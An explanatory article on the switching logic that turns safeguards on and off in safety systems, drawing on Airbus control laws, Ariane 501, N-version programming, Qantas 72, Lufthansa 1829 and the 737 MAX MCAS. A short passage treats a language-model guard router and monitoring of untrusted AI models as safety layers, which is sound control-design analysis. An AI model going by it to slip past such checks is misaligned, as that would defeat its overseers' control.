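# Failure modes of the rule-switching layer in layered safety systems

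## What a rule-switching layer is and what it can get wrong

A rule-switching layer is the part of a safety system that decides which safeguards are active at a given moment, a safeguard being any function that prevents or limits harm. The flight control computers of an Airbus airliner contain one. In ordinary flight these computers work under a set of rules that Airbus calls "normal law". The pilot moves a sidestick, and the computers work out how far the control surfaces on the wings and tail should move, within fixed limits. A pilot who holds the stick hard over gets 67 degrees of bank and no more. The nose goes no higher than 30 degrees above the horizon and no lower than 15 below it, and pulling the stick all the way back does not stall the wing. Airbus calls these limits protections. They depend on working sensors and computers, and when enough of those fail the aircraft drops to "alternate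 law", under which it still obeys the stick but has lost some of the protections. SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws*, an article in an online reference work on aviation safety, gives the steps for the long-haul A330:

| Law | Examples of what brings it on | Protections |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Default in flight | Pitch attitude, load factor (g-forces), high speed, high angle of attack, bank angle |
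| Alternate 1 | One faulty elevator; one faulty air-data unit; loss of the flap position sensors | Load factor and bank angle stay; pitch attitude goes; a stall warning replaces automatic stall protection |
| Alternate 2 | Both engines out; faults in two air-data units or two inertial units | Load factor stays; pitch attitude and bank angle go; high speed and high angle of attack go in some cases |
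| Direct | Failure of all three primary computers or all three inertial units | None |

Below direct law there is a mechanical backup, with which the crew can hold the aircraft level while they reset the computers.

According to Airbus (2023), the normal-law protections survive any single system failure, and only certain combinations of failures can remove some or all of them. SKYbrary, however, lists a single faulty elevator as enough to cause alternate law 1 and the loss of pitch attitude protection. The difference may be due to aircraft type or to what Airbus counts as a system failure. In both accounts, the aircraft loses protections as faults accumulate.

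### Why not leave every safeguard on

Some safeguards do harm in the wrong situation. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wing after touchdown. They destroy the wing's lift, which puts the aircraft's weight on its wheels and makes the brakes more effective. If they rise in flight, the aircraft drops. On July 5, 1970, the spoilers of an Air Canada DC-8 deployed at the wrong moment during a landing at Toronto. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident McDonnell Douglas DC-8-63 CF-TIW, Sunday 5 July 1970* records that all 109 people on board died. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires some means of preventing inadvertent in-flight use of drag devices meant only for the ground, if that use could be hazardous.

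Designers cannot always tell in advance which devices are dangerous in this way. Thrust reversers, which redirect engine thrust to slow an aircraft on the runway, can also deploy in flight. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 767, both it and Boeing believed that a crew could control and land the aircraft with a reverser deployed. The FAA's *Boeing 767-300ER* describes how the investigation of the Lauda Air accident proved them wrong.

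Safeguards can also conflict. When an Airbus flies too fast, high-speed protection applies a steady nose-up order to slow it down. Raising the nose increases the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, and too large an angle stalls the wing. High-angle-of-attack protection therefore works against the nose-up order. The designers resolved this conflict by ranking the protections, and according to SKYbrary, angle-of-attack protection has priority over all the others.

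Computational load is another reason. One way to keep a robot safe is to calculate, in every control cycle, all the states it could reach in the near future and check that none is dangerous. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, note that tight calculations of this kind typically require too much computation to run live when the robot's dynamics are nonlinear, and that a check that overruns its time slot compromises the protection it was meant to give. Some designs avoid this by running a simple one-step prediction all the time and starting the heavier calculation only when the predicted state leaves the region that engineers have already shown to be recoverable.

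Operators of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, may mask certain protection conditions while they set the machine up with a beam too weak to damage equipment. Sakharov (2026) points out in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* that masked conditions must be back in force before the beam becomes strong enough to do damage.

### The layer as a state machine

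All of these arrangements fit one simple picture, the state machine: a system that is always in exactly one of a fixed set of states and moves between them by rule. In a rule-switching layer the states are modes, and each mode has its own list of active safeguards. In symbols,

*m*′ = δ(*m*, *x*), active safeguards = *A*(*m*′)

where *m* is the current mode, *x* the latest inputs, δ the transition rule, *m*′ the mode that follows, and *A* the table that gives each mode its list. A trigger is a condition on *x* that makes δ return a new mode. With ten safeguards, each either on or off, there are 1,024 possible lists. Designers normally allow only a handful of them, and a good deal of the engineering goes into making sure that the system never ends up in one of the others.

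The rule can be very short. *Toward the Cognitive--Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes an autonomous racing vehicle with three modes: normal, degradation (lower speed limits) and emergency stop. Several checks run in parallel, each selects a mode, and the vehicle adopts the most conservative one. At the LHC the rule is a long logical AND. Each protection condition is 1 if it permits operation and 0 if it does not, and the beam may circulate only while every condition that the current mode requires is 1. Sakharov adds that redundant channels, voting and mode-dependent masks complicate this in real installations.

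One change of mode on an A330 shows the parts of the layer. The input is the air data (airspeed, altitude and related values), which three separate units supply and the flight control computers compare. The rule is that faults in two of the three units trigger alternate law 2. The change of mode then removes bank angle and pitch attitude protection but keeps load factor protection. The fallback, meaning whatever takes over after a switch, is a simpler set of control rules in which the sidestick commands roll directly. In practice the fallback also includes the crew, because the autopilot may disconnect at the same moment, as the Flight Safety Foundation describes in its account of the Air France 447 crash.

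The system then notifies the people operating it. The cockpit display shows "ALTN LAW: PROT LOST", but pilots need the status page and other warnings to tell whether the protections are reduced or completely lost, according to FlyByWire Simulations, which documents an Airbus for flight simulators. The same message appears in direct law, together with an amber instruction to trim by hand.

The last part is the manual override. On the Boeing 777, for example, the crew can use a switch to disconnect the primary flight computers and put the aircraft in direct mode, which has no envelope protections, even if nothing has failed.

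### Simplex, interlocks and guard routers

The textbook form of the layer is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering work, credits to Sha's work of 2001. Phan, Yang and colleagues, in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe three components. An advanced controller runs the system in normal conditions and can be complex and unproven. A baseline controller is simple enough for engineers to certify in advance that it keeps the system safe. A decision module, also certified, monitors the system's state and switches control to the baseline controller before safety is lost. The safety guarantee therefore holds even if the advanced controller contains bugs or is a neural network that nobody fully understands. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with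 Foundation Models*, describe this as separating capability from authority. The baseline controller need not do the advanced controller's job, and may only be able to brake to a stop or hover in place.

The price is that the guarantee now rests on the decision module and the baseline controller, and on the engineers having certified both correctly.

Simplex switches to a more cautious fallback when danger approaches, so a needless switch mostly reduces performance. An Airbus switches laws when it loses equipment that its protections depend on, and the fallback law has fewer protections, so a needless drop to alternate law makes the aircraft less safe.

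Plant interlocks are older and usually simpler. An interlock stops a machine, or blocks the next step of a process, unless certain conditions hold. For example, it may shut a valve when pressure climbs or keep a pump from starting against a closed line. Sakharov distinguishes interlocks, which restrict what the system can do next, from alarms, which only inform people. The LHC's Beam Interlock System collects signals from magnets, beam-loss monitors and other equipment around the machine, and requests extraction of the beam when a required signal disappears.

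A guard router does similar work in a language-model service, deciding which checks a request gets and which model answers it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes one. Automated classifiers check every request to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, and many flagged requests go to a less capable model instead, Opus 5 for biology and Opus 4.8 for offensive hacking techniques. Users see a notice and can switch back. They can also turn off automatic switching, but this override is much weaker than the Boeing's because the classifiers keep running and a flagged request pauses the conversation.

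Research on supervising untrusted AI models also uses a component of this kind, one that chooses how closely to check each action.

### Four errors

Researchers study the switching layer less than the controllers it switches between. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, notes that the logic for handing over between redundant systems has its own failure modes, and that the literature on safety algorithms tends to under-represent them. Apart from breaking down, the switching layer can go wrong in four ways.

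In a missed activation, a safeguard stays off when it is needed. Suppose an airliner has touched down on a wet runway but its computers still classify it as flying. The ground spoilers stay flat, the wheels carry little weight, and the aircraft uses up runway it needs for braking.

A spurious activation is the reverse error, in which the safeguard comes on when nothing calls for it. For example, a biologist with a legitimate question about a virus may get an answer from a weaker model. Anthropic describes its blocking safeguards as intentionally broad and acknowledges false positives. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* argues that this tradeoff is justified because misuse of the model in biology could be catastrophic.

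Sakharov treats spurious actions at an accelerator mainly as a loss of operating time, and recommends better diagnostics and signal checks rather than weaker protection. That advice is sound for a machine that can stop at little risk, but it does not carry over to every safeguard. The DC-8 at Toronto crashed because a safeguard came on. The harm from a spurious activation depends on what the safeguard does to a healthy system, and designers have to work that out for each safeguard separately.

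The layer may also respond to a real problem with the wrong safeguard. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a flagged request to Claude Opus 5 either falls back to a less capable model or is blocked outright, depending on the type of classifier that fires. If a request that should be blocked triggers only a fallback classifier, a log would show that the layer acted, but the less capable model would still receive a request that no model should answer.

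Finally, the right safeguard can act too late. An active safeguard must detect the problem, decide and act before harm occurs, which Sakharov writes as τ_prot < τ_avail. If a fault needs five milliseconds to damage a magnet and the protection chain needs six, the magnet is damaged even though the interlock identifies the fault correctly. Some faults at the LHC develop faster than any active safeguard could respond, so the machine also has passive absorbers, which need no decision. Jäger and colleagues point out that switching can also happen too early. If a decision module is too cautious in estimating what its fallback can recover from, it switches prematurely and the system loses performance with no gain in safety.

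### When the layer itself breaks

A layer can also fail completely, as when a cable comes loose, a computer crashes, or a check returns no answer. Designers must decide beforehand whether the system will then fail open, which lets operation continue without the safeguard, or fail closed, which stops or blocks the operation.

The LHC fails closed. If the signal path that carries a required permit breaks, the permit is lost and the LHC dumps the beam. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) applies the same principle to an AI agent that supervises a simulated distillation plant. Whenever the agent proposes new settings, a safety gate copies the state of the plant, simulates the next thirty minutes under those settings and tests the result against nine safety constraints. The gate blocks the proposal if any constraint fails or if the simulation does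 not run.

An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so it has no such option. When the electronics that drive the Boeing 777's control surfaces lose contact with all three primary flight computers, they revert to direct mode and pass the pilot's commands straight through. The pilot can still fly but loses envelope protection, so in the terms used here the system fails open, and it is hard to see what else it could do. Whether failing closed is safer depends on whether stopping is safe. Sakharov makes the related point that fail-safe behavior is always specific to a protection function and a hazard, never an absolute property of a component.

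Redundancy can postpone the choice, because a spare channel may keep the safeguard working after one failure. But either policy takes effect only if the system detects the failure. If the layer fails silently and permission stays in place, operation continues as though the safeguard were there. This is a latent failure, and it may stay hidden until a second fault occurs and the missing safeguard is needed.

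## Why one failed switch can defeat several safeguards at once

Designers often justify having several safeguards by multiplying their failure rates. Suppose that three safeguards each fail on one demand in 100, a demand being an occasion when the system needs them. If the failures are independent, all three fail together on 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of demands, or once in a million. Now suppose that a single switch controls all three, and that on one demand in 10,000 it wrongly leaves them off. The three safeguards then fail together about once in 10,000 demands, roughly a hundred times as often. The formula is

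P(all three fail) = *q* + (1 − *q*) · *p*₁ · *p*₂ · *p*₃

where *q* is the chance that the switch leaves the safeguards off and *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are their own failure rates. Sakharov gives the same formula for two barriers and calls it illustrative, not a general law of reliability. Putting other numbers into it shows which improvements are worth making.

| Design | All three fail on about |
|---|---|
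| No shared switch | 1 demand in 1,000,000 |
| One switch can turn off all three | 1 in 9,900 |
| The same, with each safeguard ten times better | 1 in 10,000 |
| The same, with the switch ten times better instead | 1 in 91,000 |
| The original switch, able to turn off only two of the three | 1 in 500,000 |

Improving the safeguards barely reduces joint failures, because no safeguard works while it is off. Putting one safeguard outside the switch's control reduces joint failures about fiftyfold.

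The formula assumes that a failed switch always disables all three safeguards, and that they fail independently when the switch works. The second assumption is often wrong. Sakharov distinguishes redundancy, where more than one element can do the job, from independence, where the failure of one element does not make the failure of another much more likely. For example, the LHC's monitoring systems detect different physical signs of trouble but may all rely on the same equipment to dump the beam.

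### The beta-factor model

A shared switch is a common cause that an engineer can point to on a diagram. Others are harder to list in advance, such as a technician who miscalibrates both pressure sensors on the same morning. Industrial safety standards usually cover these with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, split the failure rate λ of one channel into two parts:

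λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

The first part is the channel's independent failures. The second is the fraction β that hits every channel at once.

Suppose two channels each fail on 1 demand in 100, and either one alone can keep the system safe. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.0001 of demands. With β at 5%, the independent part is (0.95 × 0.01)², or about 0.00009, and the common part is 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.0005. The total is about 0.0006, six times the first estimate. Adding a third channel lowers it only to 0.0005, because in this model a common cause disables every channel.

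The result depends heavily on β, and engineers often get β from a checklist. The checklist in IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, has 37 questions about topics such as physical separation, diversity and training. The answers give a β of 0.5% to 5% for logic solvers, the computers that decide when to act, and 1% to 10% for sensors and valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many questions are ambiguous and that the standard does not explain its scores.

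Field data suggest that the usual β values are too low. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They proposed values of 11% to 20%, compared with 5% to 7% in the industry's data handbook. At 15%, their figure for gas detectors, the worked example gives about 0.0016 instead of 0.0006. Results varied widely between installations, and some had no common-cause failures in certain equipment groups. The study covered valves, dampers, detectors and transmitters, so it gives no β for switching logic.

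For a rule-switching layer, modeling the switch explicitly is better than raising β. Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish explicit modeling, in which the analyst enters each known common cause as its own event, from implicit modeling, in which β covers the remaining causes. The switch is a known cause, so it belongs in the calculation as its own event with its own *q*. An analyst who leaves it inside a general β of 5% could miss the component that most needs work.

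### Ariane 501

On June 4, 1996, Europe's Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight. It carried two inertial reference units, which measure a rocket's attitude and movement, with one active and the other running in parallel as a standby. If the main computer detected that the active unit had failed, it would switch to the standby, provided the standby was working. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) explains why having a standby did not prevent the loss of the rocket.

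The two units had identical hardware and software, and the software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One function aligned the unit before lift-off. It served no purpose in flight, but it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off because of an Ariane 4 requirement. It calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which can't hold a number above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity much faster than Ariane 4, so the value grew too large and the conversion produced an error.

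The specification required a unit to report the failure and shut down its processor after any such error. The standby unit did this first, and the active unit followed in the next 72-millisecond data cycle, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. It read a diagnostic pattern from the active unit as flight data and swiveled the engine nozzles to their limits. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of flight, the air loads tore the boosters loose, and the self-destruct system fired as designed.

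A beta-factor of 5% would have been far too low here. When two copies of a program receive nearly the same inputs, a fault like this one stops both at nearly the same moment, so β is close to 100%. The board traced the shutdown rule to the Ariane program's habit of considering only random hardware failures, which a backup can handle. In this case, the rule shut down two units whose hardware was working.

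Engineers had identified seven variables whose conversion might fail, and they protected four. They left the other three unprotected partly to keep the processor's workload under 80%. They had reasoned that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. Nobody tested the units against Ariane 5's trajectory, and the main flight simulations replaced them with software. According to the board, a ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the failure.

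### Would a different backup have helped?

A standby unit with different software might have kept working. Engineers call this approach design diversity, and its best-known form in software is N-version programming. Separate teams each write a program from the same specification, all the versions run together, and a voter takes the majority answer. The predicted gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

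In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on the same million inputs, and counted a version as failing on an input if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program.

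Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If failures had been independent, about 127 inputs would have caused multiple programs to fail, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post that reworks the data. Knight and Leveson put the excess at about 100 standard deviations. Roughly half of the faults involved more than one program. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited.

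Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, the leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the experiment used classroom programmers and a casual process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that published failure rates. The UCLA study that supposedly contradicted them counted identical faults and didn't test whether failures coincided. In a later NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, a team that included one of the critics also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

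The critics had a point about scope, since the experiment covered one small program and Knight and Leveson themselves said the result might not extend to others. But Knight and Leveson have the stronger case on independence, because their critics offered no statistical test that supported independence.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers. Of 69 programs from five agent systems in three languages, 48 passed the acceptance test. At least two of those 48 failed together on 429 of the million inputs, where 115 were expected. Many contained the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle, they calculated the circle through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

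Voting still helped, reducing the average number of inputs that caused a failure from 387 for single programs to 131 for majority votes of three. The gain was uneven, however. More than half of the single-program failures came from one very bad version, which the other two programs in a trio could easily outvote. About two thirds of the trios never failed. The rest failed on about 416 inputs each on average, close to the 419 on which two or more programs in every language failed together. Voting therefore removed mistakes that only one program made but did little about shared ones.

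A backup switch of a different design is therefore worth having, but the two failure rates cannot simply be multiplied. If either switch can turn the safeguards on and each misses 1 demand in 10,000, multiplication gives a joint failure once in 100 million demands. If 5% of the failures are shared, both switches fail together about once in 200,000 demands. That is 20 times better than one switch alone, but 500 times worse than the multiplied figure.

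Testing cannot confirm such low rates either. It would take about 300 million demands without a joint failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one in 100 million. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption for ultra-reliable software.

A less demanding way to use diversity is to compare two programs and act when they disagree. Knight and Leveson describe two systems that do this. On the Airbus A310, the slat and flap control system disconnects if its two programs differ by more than a set threshold. In the Gothenburg area, Swedish State Railways turned the signals red when its two programs disagreed. The comparison misses a fault only when both programs make the same mistake, or mistakes too similar for it to catch. But the method only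 works where the system can enter a safe state after a disagreement, and a rocket in flight can't safely stop.

Using different programs also helps little if they all read the same bad input. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) argues that when AI models vote on whether to authorize an action, models from different developers still fail together if they all judge the same faulty evidence. Similarly, frozen sensors that agree with each other can outvote a good one, even when the software behind the vote is diverse.

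### Software faults in nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators have dealt with this problem for decades because a plant's redundant safety channels often run the same software. Under a 1993 policy, the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, requires a diverse means of protection wherever a common failure could disable a safety function. Under its guidance, applicants must also assume that a shared software defect could cause a spurious activation, which the NRC treats as the possible start of an accident.

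The most recent operating evidence is in *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (Liu and Ma, 2026), a study for the NRC. As *GURU* summarizes it, the main common-cause concern in digital control is systematic software faults, which are present in every identical copy, and the established defense is design diversity. The Ariane failure fits this pattern. How often the pattern occurs is much less clear. *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) notes that operating experience is limited and that the industry does not classify failure modes consistently. Any β for nuclear software therefore still rests largely on judgment.

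### The case for fewer modes

One way to avoid the danger of a shared switch is to do without it. If a safeguard is always on, a switch set to the wrong mode cannot leave it inactive. Each extra mode also adds transitions that can go wrong. A layer with three modes has up to six transitions, and one with six modes has up to thirty. Rausand and Lundteigen list simpler design among the defenses against common-cause failure, because it leaves fewer places for hidden connections, such as a configuration flag that disables both the blocking of a dangerous request and the logging that would reveal it.

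Some safeguards, such as ground spoilers, do harm when they are on at the wrong time. The harm can also be milder, as with a safety monitor for self-driving cars discussed in *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026). The monitor watches constantly for obstacles the main system has missed. Its only response is a full stop, and it can make the car drive much less efficiently even when the main system has no fault. The paper's remedy keeps the monitor on but makes its response less drastic. The monitor first reports which limit the main system's plan would break and requests a new plan, and it overrides the main system only if no safe plan comes back.

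Ariane 501 supports both adding and removing mode changes. The alignment function was not a safeguard, but it did damage because nobody had arranged for it to stop at lift-off. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* first calls for switching the function off at lift-off, which adds a mode change. The third recommendation removes a mode change by not allowing any sensor to stop sending its best available data.

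A rough calculation can show whether it is safer to switch a given safeguard on when needed or leave it on all the time. Suppose the safeguard is needed once in 10,000 flights, and the switch fails to turn it on once in 10,000 demands. The switch then causes one missed activation per 100 million flights. Switching is safer if leaving the safeguard on would cause equally serious harm more often than the switch does, counting both its missed and its spurious activations. Switching is clearly safer for spoilers. For a safeguard that does no harm in any mode, such as the passive absorbers at the LHC, a switch only adds a way to fail.

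## Bad sensor data that switches protections on or off

A working switch can still select the wrong mode if it receives false readings. Airliners measure the angle of attack with small vanes on the sides of the nose, which turn with the airflow. A bird can bend a vane, ice can jam it, and a workshop can miscalibrate it. If the vane reads too high, the computers may push the nose down when the aircraft is not close to a stall. If it sticks at a low reading, stall protection may stay off during a real stall.

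### How the computers choose between readings

According to the FAA (2020), the air data units on the Boeing 737 MAX detect a broken circuit in a vane and stop marking its data as valid. They do not detect a bent or miscalibrated vane, because its circuit still works. To catch these errors, the computers have to compare one sensor with another.

When two sensors disagree, comparing them shows that something is wrong but not which sensor is at fault. With three, the computers can use the median, the middle of the three values. Suppose the true angle of attack is 2° and the vanes read 2.0°, 2.1° and 50°. The average is about 18°, which could set off stall protection, while the median is 2.1°.

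The A330 also rejects outliers, as the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) describes in detail. Its flight control computers check the three angle-of-attack values 25 times a second. If one differs from the median by more than a set threshold for more than one second, the computers ignore that air data unit for the rest of the flight without warning the crew. The one-second requirement, a persistence timer, prevents the computers from rejecting a working unit because of a momentary glitch.

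These methods all assume that most of the sensors are right. Suppose that the threshold is 3°, the true angle is 1.2°, and two vanes have frozen in place:

| Vane | Reading | Distance from median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 4.5° | 0° | Kept |
| 2 (frozen) | 4.6° | 0.1° | Kept |
| 3 (working) | 1.2° | 3.3° | Rejected after one second |

The computers now use an angle more than 3° too high. Later comparisons won't reveal the error, because the difference between two frozen vanes' readings never changes.

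Vanes on the same aircraft are exposed to the same cold air and maintenance, so a single cause can easily freeze two of them. The Flight Safety Foundation recounts a 2008 case in which two vanes on an A320 near Perpignan stopped moving shortly after the aircraft reached 32,000 feet. Water that had entered both sensors during a rinse three days earlier had frozen.

Two vanes can also be wrong together when neither has a fault. The A330 and A340 have vane 1 on the left of the nose and vanes 2 and 3 close together on the right. When the aircraft flies slightly sideways, both right-hand vanes may give a false angle. On an A340 test flight in December 1991, vanes 2 and 3 were temporarily wrong, and the computers rejected the unit connected to vane 1, which was correct. Airbus rewrote the rule to prevent this, but the new rule contained the flaw that led to injuries on Qantas flight 72.

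### Qantas 72

Under the new rule, the computers used the average of vanes 1 and 2, one from each side, and kept vane 3 as a check. If vane 1 or 2 differed too much from the median, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds. Airbus considered this the longest the aircraft could rely on an old value while maneuvering, so when the time was up, the computers used the current readings from vanes 1 and 2 without first checking them against the median.

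On October 7, 2008, Qantas 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet on its way from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began to send brief false values, or spikes. The unit had probably combined the value of one measurement with the label of another. It marked the false angles of attack as valid. The flight computers filtered out almost all of them, but the filter failed when two spikes came 1.2 seconds apart. Airbus later reproduced the first failure in a simulation:

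| Time after first spike began | Unit 1 sends | Computers' response | Angle used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | Average vanes 1 and 2 | 2.3° |
| 0 s | A spike | Hold the last good value and start the one-second timer | 2.3° |
| Under 1 s | A normal value again | Keep unit 1, because the spike was too short to reject it | 2.3° |
| 1.2 s | A second spike, of 50.6° | End the hold and average vanes 1 and 2 unchecked | 26° |

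At 26°, two functions pushed the nose down. High-angle-of-attack protection moved the elevators, the control surfaces that pitch the aircraft, by 4°. Another function, which counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed, added 6°. The captain pulled back on the sidestick immediately, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. The nose dropped to 8.4° below the horizon, and almost everyone not strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later.

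A larger error would have done less harm. If the second spike had been about 58° instead of 50.6°, the average angle of attack would have passed 30°, and the computers would have treated it as implausible. They would then have dropped to alternate law, which has no high-angle-of-attack protection, and the elevators would have moved less.

Airbus had analyzed the new rule before the aircraft entered service. The only way it found for false data to cause such a pitch-down was for two units to send wrong angles at the same time, and it estimated the chance of that at below one in a billion per flight hour. Airbus knew that spikes occurred but had seen very few on any one flight. The unit manufacturer's analysis of possible failures did not include repeated spikes either.

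The rule still met the certification standard. The Qantas flight was the only such event in over 28 million flight hours, which is within the rate the standard allowed for a "hazardous" failure. The ATSB concluded that engineers could probably have found the flaw by working through every type of input in each of the algorithm's modes, especially at the transitions between modes. According to a separate ATSB (2011) notice, Airbus has since redesigned the algorithm so that wrong data from any one unit cannot affect it, but that does not cover wrong data from two units.

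### Lufthansa 1829

On November 5, 2014, two angle-of-attack vanes froze on a Lufthansa A321 climbing out of Bilbao with 109 people on board. According to the *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigators, the recorded angles for vanes 1 and 2 stuck at 4.2° and 4.6°. As long as the computers accepted both vanes, they calculated the angle of attack from those two and did not use vane 3.

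A reading of about 4.5° was harmless at first. But the angle at which stall protection comes on gets smaller as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound, and the A321 was accelerating. About seven minutes after the first vane froze, the limit had fallen to 4.2° and the calculated angle was 0.3° above it. With the autopilot on, the angle can exceed the limit by one degree before the autopilot disconnects and the protection takes over, so the protection stayed off. Then the co-pilot, who had noticed something odd about the speed display, switched the autopilot off. The protection came on at once and lowered the nose.

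The co-pilot pulled the sidestick as far as three quarters of the way back, but the descent still reached 4,000 feet per minute. The captain took over, pulled all the way back and leveled off at about 27,000 feet, some 4,000 feet below where the descent began. About a minute after the protection came on, the computers rejected the air data unit connected to vane 3, the only working vane.

Nobody was hurt, but for most of the next hour the captain had to hold the stick more than halfway back to stay level. The crew's handbook had no procedure for this. The crew exchanged text messages with the airline's technicians, who had received the readings from all three vanes automatically. At the technicians' suggestion, the crew switched off unit 3, which changed nothing because the computers were already ignoring it, and then switched it back on. The technicians then realized that vanes 1 and 2 might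 be frozen and suggested switching off unit 2. When the crew did this, the computers had only one unit left that they accepted, so they dropped to alternate law and the protection switched off. The crew could then let go of the stick, and the autopilot worked again.

About a month later, Airbus told operators that if two or three vanes stick at the same angle, even full back stick may not stop the nose from dropping. Its interim procedure was for pilots to switch off two of the three air data units, deliberately creating a failure that takes the aircraft out of the protected mode. This works, but the pilots have to diagnose the problem while the aircraft is descending. European regulators made the procedure mandatory the next day and issued a similar order for the A330 and A340.

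### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack vanes, but a function called MCAS originally used data from only one at a time. The MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted higher and farther forward, which makes the control column feel too light as the aircraft approaches a stall. MCAS compensates by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It operates only when the pilot is flying manually with the flaps up. MCAS is a safeguard in a loose sense, since Boeing designed it to meet rules on how the controls must feel.

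According to the FAA, MCAS activated when the angle of attack passed a threshold, and moved the stabilizer by up to 2.5°. If the pilot countered this with the electric trim switch, which also moves the stabilizer, releasing the switch reset MCAS. Five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabilizer again if the angle-of-attack reading was still high. Each command added to the last, regardless of the stabilizer's position. After several activations, the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the control column alone.

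On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a miscalibrated replacement vane. MCAS and the pilots moved the stabilizer back and forth about 24 times, according to Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*, before the aircraft crashed and killed all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the design's reliance on a single sensor (quoted in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*, 2019). On March 10, 2019, a false reading from one vane also activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and all 157 people on board died. Regulators around the world then grounded the MAX.

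Leeham News puts most of the blame on the reset. It argues that a false activation would have caused no trouble if MCAS had been unable to act again until the angle of attack fell below the threshold. This is largely convincing, because a single command could move the stabilizer by no more than 2.5°, which the crew could trim out. But the one-vane trigger also mattered, because it allowed a single bad vane to activate MCAS.

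Boeing changed MCAS so that it acts only once each time the angle of attack rises above the threshold, and stops while the pilots can still control pitch with the column. The computers also compare the readings from the two vanes. If the readings differ by more than 5.5° for a set time, MCAS and the related speed trim function switch off for the rest of the flight, and a warning light comes on. If they agree, MCAS uses the median of the two current readings and its own previous result. For example, if one vane stays at 3° while the other swings between 1° and 5°, the result stays at 3°, whereas an average would swing between 2° and 4°.

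The fix is a new switching rule, with a trigger (a 5.5° difference between the vanes), a timer and a mode in which MCAS is off, so it has its own failure modes. A vane that is 5° wrong can pass the test, and so can two vanes with the same error. The cockpit message that the vanes disagree appears only when they differ by more than 10° for ten seconds, so a 7° difference switches MCAS off without triggering that message.

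As an exception, if an air data unit detects a broken vane circuit, MCAS keeps working with the other vane, relying on a single vane as it did before the accidents. The FAA accepted this because it considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and because a false reading could then cause only one MCAS command. Protection against a repeat of the accidents then comes from the limit on what MCAS can do rather than from comparing vanes.

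### How much agreement to require

Requiring more sensors to agree before a safeguard comes on makes spurious activations rarer and missed activations more common. To see how much, suppose each sensor gives a false alarm on one flight in 1,000 and misses one real danger in 1,000, and that the sensors fail independently:

| Safeguard comes on if | Spurious activation | Missed activation |
|---|---|---|
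| The only sensor detects danger | 1 flight in 1,000 | 1 danger in 1,000 |
| Either of two does | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Both of two do | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 500 |
| At least two of three do | About 1 in 330,000 | About 1 in 330,000 |

With two sensors, a designer can lower one error rate only by raising the other. A third sensor lowers both, but a common cause such as ice can make the real rates much higher than those in the bottom row.

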